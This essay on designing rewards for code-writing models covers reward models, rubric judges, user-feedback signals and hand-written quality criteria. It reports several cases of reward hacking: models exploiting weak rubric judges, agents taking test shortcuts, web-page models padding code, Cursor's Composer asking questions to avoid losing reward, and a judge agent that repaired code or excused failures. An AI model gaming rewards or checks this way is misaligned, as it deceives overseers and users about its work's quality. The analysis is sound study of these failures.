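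Learned scores can still help in reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (2025) describes a reward model that judges an agent's work on a software project without running any tests. Using it in training gave a result three percentage points higher on SWE-bench Verified than a reward based on tests alone. *CodeScaler* (2026) goes further and replaces the tests with a learned score. Unlike tests, a reward model can give a high score to plausible code with invalid syntax, so *CodeScaler* still needs some hand-written rules. It scores only answers that contain a single block of valid code. It also adjusts the scores, because the Bradley–Terry loss does not guarantee that invalid code gets the lowest one.

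Researchers have known about the underlying problem for years. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a "gold" reward model took the place of human reviewers, and a second reward model learned from its verdicts. As a language model moved further from its starting behaviour in pursuit of the second model's score, the gold score rose at first and then fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, have since worked out how this depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

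√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K measures how far the language model has moved from its starting behaviour. Spending more computation on optimisation increases K, but once K exceeds log M it brings no further improvement and risks making the model worse.

More comparisons raise the limit only very slowly. Taken literally, the formula means that doubling the improvement requires raising the number of comparisons to the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and picked the best of up to 8,192 answers. The formula fitted the peak improvement closely (R² of 0.992), though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (0.990). A 70-billion-parameter model supplied all the preferences, and the researchers leave tests with human preferences to future work. If the result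 also holds for human preferences, computation alone will not turn a modest set of human choices into a reliable reward, because the reward will be limited by how much new information developers collect about what people want.

### Rubrics that a model applies

A rubric is partly written and partly learned. People or a language model write the criteria, and another language model decides whether an answer meets them. The reward is usually the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A rubric for `find_user` might give a weight of 5 to returning the right record, 3 to not revealing any other record to an attacker, and 2 to handling a missing user. If program B met every criterion except the security one, it would earn 0.7.

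A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model, but models can exploit it too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, using medical and science questions. They trained a model against one judge, then had three stronger judges apply the same rubric. When the training judge was weak, the model's reward kept rising while its score from the stronger judges levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly earned points that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. A common mistake was to give credit for meeting only half of a two-part requirement. In code, a judge of this kind might give full marks for "checks the name and logs failed lookups" to a program that only logs failed lookups.

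A better training judge reduced these errors to between 15% and 21% of new points in medicine, with no upward trend. But a stronger judge cannot correct for something the rubric omits. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model covered more of the rubric's points but became less accurate and less concise.

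*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Noise tends to average out over many attempts, but a bias, such as one towards long answers, pushes every update in the same direction. Three other papers propose remedies. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some of the rubric's points at each training step, which makes it harder for a model to adapt to any one version of the rubric. *MetaRubric* (2026) uses the model's errors during training to rewrite and reweight the points, while keeping the original rubric's intended requirements.

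### A judge that uses the web page

Developers turn to rubrics for code such as web pages because a page can run without errors and still look terrible, and ordinary tests don't check how it looks. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team describes a judge that scores each page against a checklist averaging 25.9 items. Over a third of the items concern whether the page works, and the others cover its content, appearance, layout, ease of use and technical quality. The judge reads the code, looks at screenshots and gives each item a score from 0 to 10.

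The team compared the judge with human evaluations of eight models on 671 tasks. The judge's ranking of the models correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 or 0.91, depending on which language model did the judging. The two rankings disagreed on the order of only three or four of the 28 pairs of models. But when comparing two individual pages, the judge agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time, though ties may explain part of the low agreement. Errors on single pages can cancel out when a benchmark averages scores over hundreds of pages, but reinforcement learning rewards each page separately, so good rankings of models are weak evidence that a judge will work in training.

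When the team did train against judges that only read code and looked at screenshots, the models learned to write longer and longer styling and script code, which raised their scores. The team therefore built a judge that operates the page:

1. A language model reads the checklist and a description of the page, then plans a series of actions, such as clicking a menu or filling in a form.
2. A program carries out the actions in a real browser and records what happens.
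3. Another language model scores the recording and the code against the checklist.

The older judge might accept a menu that exists in the code but never opens, whereas the new one can detect the failure. Reinforcement learning with the new judge led to higher test scores than with the judges it replaced, and the code stayed about the same length.

The team also used it to choose the best of four pages for each task and trained a model on the selected pages. The model's score in a human evaluation rose from 78 to 84. Its rating on an automated benchmark rose by 36 points, but repeated runs of the evaluation could differ by 30 points. The team did not report the same experiment with a static judge or with randomly chosen pages, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training.

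This judge is closer to a grounded reward, because it scores what the page does. People still wrote much of it, including the list of possible actions and the scoring instructions. The older judge's instructions even require a score between 4 and 7 for a partly working feature. But none of this specifies how the model should build a menu, so the hand-written part restricts the model's methods less than a style rule would.

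### Predicting the test result early

Rubrics can also save computation where tests are available. A coding agent may take dozens of steps before it submits anything, and until then the tests provide no reward. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) stop each attempt after 40 steps and use a rubric to predict whether it would have succeeded. A strong model writes the rubric for each task by comparing earlier attempts that passed the tests with ones that failed. The rubric might give points for reproducing the bug or for dropping an explanation that the evidence contradicts. The researchers keep a new version of the rubric only if it matches the test results better than the last one.

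They also used a search procedure to set the weights of the points. This raised the rubrics' accuracy on new pairs of attempts from 66.4%, with the weights the model had proposed, to 72.9%. Choosing weights is one of the more arbitrary parts of writing criteria by hand, so this is a useful example of setting them better with data.

The researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks at a time and tested it on other tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

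| Training reward | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5% |
| Tests, after complete attempts | 49.7% |
| Tests after complete attempts, but learning only from the first 40 steps | 49.8% |
| Rubric, after 40 steps | 51.6% |

The rubric version used 52.7% fewer tokens during reinforcement learning, although that figure excludes the earlier attempts and the writing of the rubrics. Its 1.9-point lead is small, and the margins of error do not include differences between training runs.

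The rubric did surprisingly well, given that it agreed with the tests on only 60.9% of the pairs of attempts during training. One reason may be that it distinguished between attempts more often than the tests did. In 34.3% of groups, the tests gave no signal because every attempt passed or every attempt failed, whereas the rubric failed to distinguish between the attempts in only 9.9%. A fairly inaccurate reward may be more useful than an accurate one that often gives no signal.

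These rubrics still depend on the tests that shaped them. Of 1,891 rubrics the researchers analysed, 48.2% concerned writing the change and only 0.3% concerned risks other than the code not working. If the tests don't measure maintainability, a rubric learned from them will mostly leave it out too.

### Feedback in users' replies

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team looked for signs of approval and rejection in 125,528 recorded sessions between the company's senior engineers and a coding assistant, because users seldom state a clear verdict. A language model labelled each user reply as positive, neutral or negative about the assistant's previous work. For example, "start over" is clearly negative, and "do it" counts as positive because it approves a plan. Only 3.5% of replies were positive, partly because satisfied users tend to move on to the next job.

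The labelling instructions probably contributed to this scarcity. They tell the model to choose neutral when a reply is ambiguous and negative when it contains both praise and criticism. These precautions are reasonable, but they are still hand-written rules about what counts as approval, and a team with different rules would have recorded different preferences from the same users.

The team tried three ways of learning from the sessions, including ordinary fine-tuning, which imitates all the assistant's work equally, and a weighted version, which gives 1.2 times the normal weight to work that users approved and 0.8 times to work they rejected. People set these weights, and the results were very sensitive to them. Lowering the weight for rejected work from 0.8 to 0.5 reduced the model's average score on three software benchmarks from 44.4% to 35.1%, below the 41.8% from ordinary fine-tuning.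 Even rejected work seems to contain a lot that is worth imitating.

The third method, Span-KTO, can also push the model away from rejected work. For each stretch of work between two user replies, it calculates how much more likely the new model is to produce that work than the original model was:

r = log P(work, new model) − log P(work, original model)

Span-KTO training raises r above a running average for approved work and lowers it for rejected work. Neutral work is still used for ordinary training. On SWE-bench Verified, the model trained with Span-KTO solved 59.8% of tasks, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning. On the company's own benchmark, the figure rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Span-KTO also scored best on the other three benchmarks, though it barely beat the weighted version on one of them.

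These are large gains from records the company already had. But the benchmarks measure performance on set tasks, so the results do not show that users were happier with the new model. The engineers also all worked for one company, so their habits may have been unusual.

The team chose not to train a reward model on this feedback because it expected a stronger code model to exploit any fixed summary of what users want. Span-KTO partly avoids this risk by using recorded work, so the model being trained can't explore new ways to get favourable labels from the labelling model. The recorded work also provides no evidence of how users would react to something new.

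### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. In *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain how Cursor trains the model on whether users accept its predictions and releases a new version every hour and a half to two hours.

The model has to learn when to make no suggestion, because wrong ones distract people. Suppose Cursor wants it to show a suggestion only if the chance that the user will accept it, p, is at least 25%. The company could then give a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

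0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward for showing a suggestion is positive only when p, the probability that the user accepts it, is above 25%, so a model that maximises reward will show exactly the suggestions that Cursor wants. The model learns from users how likely they are to accept each suggestion, but a person chose the 25% threshold. To raise it to 40%, the company would only have to change the rewards to 0.6 for an accepted suggestion and −0.4 for a rejected one. A 25% threshold implies that one useful suggestion makes up for three useless ones, and acceptance data cannot show whether that ratio is right.

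Jackson and colleagues give these rewards as an illustration. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether the model can jump to other places in the code, so people have more choices to make. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than before, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests stayed the same, users accepted only about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the improvement was mostly that fewer suggestions distracted them.

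Cursor's method also replaces a more hand-built one. According to Jackson and colleagues, GitHub's Copilot in 2022 used a separate filter that calculated a score from 11 chosen features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the score was below 15%. Both companies still needed a threshold, but Cursor's model can use everything it has learned about the code to decide whether to show a suggestion. Sutton would expect this kind of change to succeed.

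Acceptance is also only a proxy for useful code. The model gets the same reward when a programmer accepts program B's unsafe query as when one accepts program A's. Cursor found with its larger agent, Composer, that real users do not prevent reward hacking either. Jackson and colleagues report that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and that it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until engineers noticed and changed the reward.

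### Judging whole projects

The longest tasks ask an agent to write a complete project from a description. Users may take a long time to discover the project's faults, and writing tests for every feature would take a lot of work. The Qwen Team therefore had another agent turn the description into a checklist, examine the code, write and run its own tests, and give an overall score. To evaluate this judge, the team compared its scores with the results of existing tests on 104 projects, using up to four attempts at each.

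In early versions, the judge sometimes repaired the code it was supposed to assess or excused failed tests. Three rounds of changes to its instructions raised the share of projects on which it picked the best attempt from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fourth round added more detailed rules, and the share fell to 59.6%. The choice of language model mattered even more. With the best instructions, the share ranged from 54.5% with DeepSeek V4 Pro to 70.4% with Claude Opus 4.7. One model's share varied by ten points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. Still, the results fit Sutton's pattern fairly well, since some human guidance helped, more of it did not, and a better general model helped most.

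The team then used a judge of this kind to select training material for a model that had scored 11.41 on such tasks.

| Training material | Number of attempts | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 9,139 | 21.61 |
| Attempts that the judge scored at least 8 out of 10 | 9,139 | 23.52 |
| All attempts | 19,050 | 24.75 |

With equal amounts of material, selecting with the judge gained 1.91 points. Training on all the attempts did better but took longer. The model trained on all of them scored 23.14, 21.15 and 24.75 at its last three checkpoints, so neither difference is much larger than the fluctuations within a single run. The judge may not have been worth using for a developer with enough attempts and computation. In all three cases, simple rules had already removed empty and malformed results.

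### Must the evaluator change with the model?

The Qwen Team's experiments show that particular rewards with known gaps can fail during training. The team's web page models exploited the static judges by writing longer code, and without a monitor, its software agents increasingly passed tests by taking shortcuts. This evidence does not establish the team's broader conclusion that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves.

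The team also did not test whether continual change was necessary. It replaced the static judges with one that uses the page, but reports no later failure of the new judge. It updated the monitor's list of shortcuts throughout training, but did not compare this with using a fixed list. It suggests training the evaluator and the model together in future work.

The team also appeals to Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given property of behaviour. An evaluator can avoid having to decide every case by requiring a proof that a program is safe and rejecting any program without one. AlphaProof improved a great deal against a proof checker with fixed rules, so a fixed reward can remain useful if it has no loopholes. But most of what people want from software is much harder to specify that precisely.

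Other studies give better evidence that evaluators can become outdated. In the early-prediction experiments, Yao and colleagues took two models, one stronger than the other, and swapped the lessons that their judges had drawn from past attempts. On 100 tasks, lessons from the stronger model's attempts raised the weaker model's success rate by one or two percentage points, while lessons from the weaker model's attempts lowered the stronger model's rate by five to seven. A judge that has learned from a weak model's mistakes may therefore mislead a better one. Yao and colleagues also found that *SWE-RM*, whose training data came mainly from a Qwen model, fell further behind their own method when it judged a model from another family. This could have the same cause, though the two models differ in other ways.

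Mahmoud and colleagues found that errors under their stronger judge did not become more common during training, even though the judge and rubric stayed the same. So a fixed evaluator can remain about equally reliable for at least one training run. Developers have good reason to check their evaluators whenever the model improves, but whether they need to replace them depends on how much room for error the evaluators leave.

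Changing the evaluator does not remove the hand-written part either. If a model could rewrite its own criteria freely, the easiest way to get more reward would be to lower the standard. *MetaRubric* therefore keeps the requirements that the original rubric was based on, Yao and colleagues accept new rubrics only if they agree better with tests, and Cursor's engineers step in when a change in Composer's behaviour looks wrong to them.

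## When a hand-written quality criterion is justified

Even an evaluator that changes along with the model relies on some decisions people made in advance, but this doesn't justify every rule they write. The four main arguments for writing a quality criterion by hand, and the four against, apply to some criteria much better than to others.

### Failures that come late or rarely

Silver and Sutton would rather reward code for its measured consequences than for people's opinion of it. This works only if the consequences appear while developers can still learn from them, and often enough to be distinguished from chance.

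Suppose a fault makes a program fail in one deployment out of 10,000. If deployments are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n deployments is 1 − 0.9999^n. For that chance to reach 95%:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

A company that deploys the program 100 times a day would have to wait 300 days just to learn that the fault exists. Showing that one way of writing the code fails half as often as another would take far longer. The company would need about 470,000 deployments of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

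Failures this rare are almost useless as a reward signal. If GRPO compared eight such programs after one deployment each, there would be a more than 99.9% chance that all eight succeeded, which would make every advantage zero. An analyser with a suitable rule could flag the fault before the first deployment.

Silver and Sutton accept that learning from physical experience can go no faster than the events involved, giving drug trials as an example. Software has similar delays. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) used a 90-day window to study the maintenance of 26,283 merged pull requests. That is a good way to compare agents, but a developer who waited three months for each reward might have replaced the model before the reward arrived.

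Developers can often provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it to happen. For example, an attack test can try a hostile name on every run, even if a real attacker may try it only once a year. Because such failures are rare, people are justified in deciding beforehand which ones matter, but tests that provoke them are a better check than rules about how code should look. Rules are better when nobody can provoke the failure reliably, as with errors that depend on the exact timing of two operations.

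### Measuring maintenance costs sooner

Maintenance problems are common but slow to appear, so researchers can expose them sooner by having the later changes made right away. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 36 projects divided into 196 stages. An agent writes the first version from scratch, then repeatedly extends its own code as new requirements arrive. One project begins as a tool for searching Python files and later has to handle other languages and search by code structure. An agent that ties its first version too closely to Python will have to rewrite much of it. Each stage starts a new session, so the agent has its earlier code but not the earlier conversation.

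None of the 15 models completed a whole project. The best model passed every test, including those from earlier stages, in 29 stages (14.8%). Snorkel AI, which helped fund the benchmark, lists a best result of 32 stages (16.33%) for GPT 6 Astra on its *SlopCode Bench* page.

The benchmark also scores the code's structure. Its erosion score gives each function a mass:

mass = cyclomatic complexity × √(lines of code)

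Erosion is the share of the total mass in functions with a complexity above 10. If a program has one function with a complexity of 19 and 100 lines, and five functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each, the large one has a mass of 190 and the others have 20 each, so erosion is 190/290, or 0.66. The agents averaged 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 human-maintained projects, and their erosion rose during 77% of attempts.

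Orlanski and colleagues checked whether the score predicted what happened at the next stage:

| Measure of the code | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.02 | 0.17 |
| Highest complexity of any function | −0.12 | 0.36 |
| Lines of code | −0.21 | 0.50 |

Erosion hardly predicted failure and only weakly predicted cost. Line count was a better predictor, although it may partly reflect how far a project had progressed. Instructions to avoid bloated code reduced erosion by 34% to 58% in three models, but the share of stages the models solved fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The cost per stage rose by an average of 12.1% across these instructions and another set that asked for a plan first.

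Two other studies measured how existing code affects later work by giving agents the same task on different versions of a project. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) had agents build on functions that either a person or an agent had written. Agents usually did worse on the agent-written version, by up to 13.1 percentage points. Across 405 cases in which only one version led to success, the size and complexity of the inherited code did not predict which version it was. When the agent-written version had changed how the code checked its input or handled errors, the odds that only the human-written version led to success were 1.83 times as high.

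*Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared how the same agents performed when building on their own earlier changes and on the original developers' changes. Agents solved the next task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code. The gap was 14.0 points when all earlier tests also had to pass, but two-thirds of the agents' starting versions already failed some of those tests. When the agents' earlier code passed them and did not already solve the next task, the agents did about as well on it as on the developers' code (2.7 points better, 95% interval −0.5 to +6.1).

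The two studies disagree about whether working agent code is harder to extend, since Patel and colleagues also required the inherited code to pass its existing tests. Neither found that greater complexity in the inherited code predicted failure on the next task. The delay is therefore a weaker reason for complexity rules than it first appears, because developers can measure fairly quickly how difficult the next few changes are. But these experiments cannot reproduce years of changing staff and requirements, and their results may not apply to people because agents did all the later work.

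### Requirements with nothing to discover

Some criteria come from a decision and do not predict anything. A project may indent its code with four spaces, a car maker may require suppliers to follow a coding standard, and a law may require a hospital to record who opens a patient's file. Four spaces is correct only because the project chose it, so experience cannot show that three would have been correct. Sutton's warning against building in what people have discovered does not apply to such criteria.

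Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark based partly on decisions of this kind. More than 20 open-source maintainers defined what makes a change acceptable in their own projects, with about 40 hours of work on each task.

A customer who must follow a coding standard needs code that complies, whatever the standard's merits. An opponent could still object that calling a rule a policy does not make it a goal. Many coding standards are collections of guesses about how to prevent mistakes, and the organisations that adopt them can still ask whether they work. Even a legal duty may specify only a result, such as keeping medical records private, and leave engineers to find the means. Whoever writes a standard therefore has good reason to keep testing it.

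Such requirements are a poor reason to train every model in one style, because a model that always uses four spaces would annoy people working on a project that uses tabs. Developers could instead reward a model for following whichever style guide comes with the task. People would still write the guide, but the model would learn a general skill, and people could change a project's style without retraining the model.

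### What happens to a quality that nobody rewards

A developer who distrusts hand-written criteria might reward passing tests and nothing else. Suppose the full reward would be:

reward = tests passed + w × security

Leaving security out means setting w to 0, which is as much a human decision as setting it to 0.5. In the REAL experiments, a model trained this way, on tests alone, wrote database programs that almost always had a security flaw. Researchers can easily miss such effects, because only 70 of the 628 studies in Kadam's review measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

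There is only partial evidence that better models will write better code without being rewarded for quality. In Kadam's comparison of thirteen current models, maintainability and security improved with capability, but efficiency did not. On SusVibes, a benchmark of real projects, leading agents wrote working but insecure code on about four tasks in ten. The models' developers may also have rewarded quality during training, as Cursor did with Composer 2, so the improvement does not show that such rewards are unnecessary.

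A more serious objection is that a bad measure of security or readability may be worse than none, because it can teach a model to prefer tidy programs that don't work. The argument from omission gives developers a reason to look for a measure of a neglected quality, but they still have to show that the measure is good enough to use as a reward.

### Rules that people can read

A written rule gives people something specific to dispute. Anyone who reads the weights that Robeyns and Aitchison chose can work out that they may favour a broken program, but nobody could find the same mistake by reading a reward model's parameters. Masud and colleagues add that tools such as compilers and analysers give repeatable results that do not depend on a model, while a learned evaluator's results may drift as models change.

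Snorkel AI publishes the rules behind SlopCodeBench's verbosity score, which measures duplicated and unnecessary code. One rule flags `a < b and b < c` and recommends `a < b < c`. A programmer who finds the longer form clearer can object to the rule and calculate how much it affects the score.

However, people can understand a rule without foreseeing how a model will respond to it. Cursor's engineers, for example, did not expect Composer to exploit their rule about invalid commands. People can also audit a learned judge by testing it on examples with known answers, without understanding its internal numbers. And the advantage of readable rules shrinks as their number grows, because their combined effect becomes hard to predict.

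### The designers' understanding as a ceiling

The main objection to hand-written criteria is that they limit a model to what the people who wrote them understood. Silver and Sutton make a similar point about reasoning: an agent trained to think as people did 300 years ago might have approached physics in Newtonian terms, and it would have needed experiments to move beyond them. Similarly, rewarding a model for low cyclomatic complexity teaches it a theory of good code from 1976.

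A hand-written rule keeps a model from finding a better program only if it excludes or penalises that program. A ban on injection flaws excludes programs that hardly anyone would want, but a complexity limit of 10 could exclude a clear function that chooses between 30 commands. A bonus for every point of complexity removed is riskier than a limit, because it keeps pushing the model towards smaller functions even when all of them are already easy to read. To use such a bonus, the designers have to be right about the whole scale, not just about where to set a limit.

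### Conventions for human readers

Rules may also preserve habits that suit people, even after machines do most of the maintenance. Trivedi and Schmitt tested this with six pairs of projects in *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026). The two versions in each pair behaved the same, but one broke far fewer of an analyser's rules. Claude Code, using Sonnet 4.6, attempted 33 tasks ten times each on both versions.

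The agent's average pass rate was 91.3% on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. On the cleaner code, it read 7.1% fewer tokens and returned 34% less often to files it had already edited. The token saving came from tasks that involved several parts of a project. On tasks centred on one complicated function, it read slightly more tokens in the cleaner version, where the logic was spread over more functions. Trivedi and Schmitt work for SonarSource, which sells the analyser, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of clean code.

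The benefit may also shrink as models improve. *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) used CodeHealth, a commercial score based on signs of poor structure such as deep nesting and duplicated logic. Medium-sized models broke code less often when they reorganised files with high scores, but Claude Code showed no significant difference. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) links the same score to how many tokens agents use in review. However, its main analysis did not adjust for file size, and in SlopCodeBench size was the better predictor of cost.

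Some conventions may suit both people and agents. Ustynov (2026), in *Beyond Human-Readable*, argues that small files will become less useful to agents, while descriptive names and type annotations will remain valuable. In his one experiment, he asked a model five questions about a log of 200 events. Abbreviating the log made it 17% shorter but raised total token use by 67%, apparently because the model had to work out the abbreviations. It answered every question correctly either way. He ran only one session per format and acknowledges that his claims about organising code are still untested.

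Defenders of coding conventions can keep those that experiments show to help the code's actual reader, whether a person or a machine. The reward then depends on experiments that developers can repeat with each new model, rather than on the conventions' reputation among programmers.

### Upkeep and gaming

Each rule needs maintenance. The SlopCodeBench paper describes 137 rules for wasteful code, and Snorkel AI's page now lists 205. An earlier version of that page, titled *Software Engineering*, reported a verbosity score of 0.269 for a GPT 5.5 run. The current page reports 0.319 for what appears to be the same run. The agent had not written any new code, so the scoring method must have changed.

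Rules are also easy to game, and splitting functions can game erosion too. In the earlier example, moving half the branches of the large function into a helper would turn one function of complexity 19 into two of complexity 10. Neither exceeds the threshold, so erosion would fall from 0.66 to 0, although the program would still contain every decision.

Models can exploit hand-written rules, and the rules need maintenance, but dropping them would not solve either problem because both also affect tests and learned judges. The maintenance is a good reason to prefer a few rules that each cover a whole class of failure. For example, a check that traces user input to database queries can catch many different injection flaws, while a rule about how to write comparisons catches only one habit.

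### Gains that may not last

Sutton expects built-in knowledge to help at first, so early improvements are not evidence against his argument. The proof-writing agents described earlier fit this pattern, since they helped a weak model and hurt stronger ones. Robeyns and Aitchison's quality reward improved small models, but Sutton would expect this whether or not the reward remained useful later.

The Bitter Lesson applies less to a criterion that states a goal, such as keeping unauthorized users out of a database, because stronger code models will still have to meet it. A rule that states a means to a goal may help less as models improve. Developers can test this by training increasingly capable models with and without the rule, then comparing them on an outcome the rule does not measure. If the rule's advantage shrinks, they should expect to drop it. A team that needs better code this year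 may still reasonably use the rule if it is easy to remove later.

### If nobody read the code again

Suppose no one ever read code again. *AI Can Do Your Homework. Now What?* (2026), a report on a workshop about computing education, mentions a man who is already close to this. He told a model that he would never read a particular codebase and that the model should organise the work for its own use.

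Tests, injection checks and targets for running time would still be justified, because they concern what the software does for its users. Rules about indentation would mostly lose their purpose. Rules requiring informative names would probably be worth keeping, because such names help models too. Trivedi and Schmitt cite a study in which replacing informative names with meaningless ones cut GPT-4o's accuracy at summarising code from 87.3% to 58.7%. Type annotations and complexity limits would be justified only if they made later changes easier or more reliable.

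If people could no longer check the code, they would lose one of the main ways to find what their tests had missed. METR's reviewers found working solutions they would not merge, and OpenAI's engineers found tests that rejected correct programs. Without such checks, a flaw the tests missed could stay hidden until it caused harm, and a failure that occurs once in 10,000 deployments could go unnoticed for a very long time. Other models could review the code, but they might have learned the same blind spots. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that people will have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents act independently for long periods, and that AI systems may become harder to interpret as they move away from human ways of thinking.

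A workshop participant gave another reason to keep code readable. People write programs because English is ambiguous, and if they could no longer read the code, they would have no exact description of what their software does. A formal specification could provide some of that description, but people would then need to be able to read the specification.

Readable code is therefore useful for both maintenance and oversight. Its value for maintenance depends on who maintains the code and may decline, but it will remain useful for oversight as long as people want to check software for themselves. Oversight also needs a different measure of readability. Developers could plant faults in programs and count how many reviewers find, instead of assuming that short functions make faults easier to see.

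### Five questions applied to five criteria

The arguments on both sides suggest five questions to ask before rewarding a model for meeting a criterion:

1. Do people want this property for itself, or as a means to something else?
2. Does it have a consequence that somebody can measure?
3. How long would it take to observe that consequence, and how much harm could happen first?
4. Should the criterion be a limit that code has to meet or a quantity to maximise?
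5. What evidence would lead the developers to change or remove it?

| Criterion | End or means | Consequence to measure | Cost of delay | Limit or quantity | Reason to revise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Mostly an end | Wrong behaviour in use | Varies with the fault | Limit | Correct code fails, or wrong code passes |
| Injection checks | End for attack tests, means for code rules | Successful attacks | Possibly years, with severe harm | Limit | An attack succeeds, or the check rejects safe code |
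| Running time | End where somebody waits or pays | The time itself | Almost none | Quantity, up to a target | Users' needs change |
| Type annotations | Means, unless the project requires them | Errors in later changes | A few changes | Limit, where required | Later changes go equally well without them |
| Complexity limits | Means | Cost and success of later changes | A few changes | Loose limit at most | The limit does not predict later trouble |

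Tests are the best-justified criterion to include in the reward, but developers need a way to find and remove faulty ones. Developers should also keep rewarding a model for passing earlier tests. In the study by Pan and colleagues, when agents inherited code that already failed some earlier tests, only 1.9% of their changes left the code passing all tests. Nobody had asked the agents to fix the old failures, so the result suggests that such failures tend to persist unless fixing them is part of the task.

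For injection flaws, an attack test and a code rule work best together, because the rule also covers attacks that nobody has thought to test. A program that fails a reliable check should earn no reward, because tidier code could offset a small deduction. The rule needs more frequent review than the test because it may reject safe queries.

Running time is easy to measure but also easy to overvalue. If a page needs to load within 200 milliseconds, a developer could use:

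reward = min(1, 200 / time in milliseconds)

A page that takes 400 milliseconds scores 0.5, and one that takes 200 scores 1. Reducing the time to 50 doesn't raise the score further, so the model has no reason to make the code harder to change for a speed-up nobody asked for. Measurements also need care, because in about half the cases Kadam examined, techniques for improving efficiency reduced the measured running time but not the number of instructions the computer executed.

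The case for type annotations is less clear. Pan and colleagues found that 26% of the inherited failures involved missing names, missing attributes or functions called in the wrong way. A type checker might catch some of these errors early, but they did not test this. A model should supply annotations where a project requires them. Developers should compare later changes to annotated and unannotated versions of the same code before rewarding annotations everywhere.

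Complexity limits have the weakest support of the five. They are only a means to an end, and when researchers measured the effort that later changes took, complexity was at best a modest predictor. A loose limit could still catch extreme cases. In one SlopCodeBench project, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded one function from 38 lines to 240, raising its complexity from 13 to 92. A complexity limit of 50 would have prevented this without affecting a function with a complexity of 12. To justify a stricter limit, developers would need evidence that it makes code easier to change or easier for people to check.
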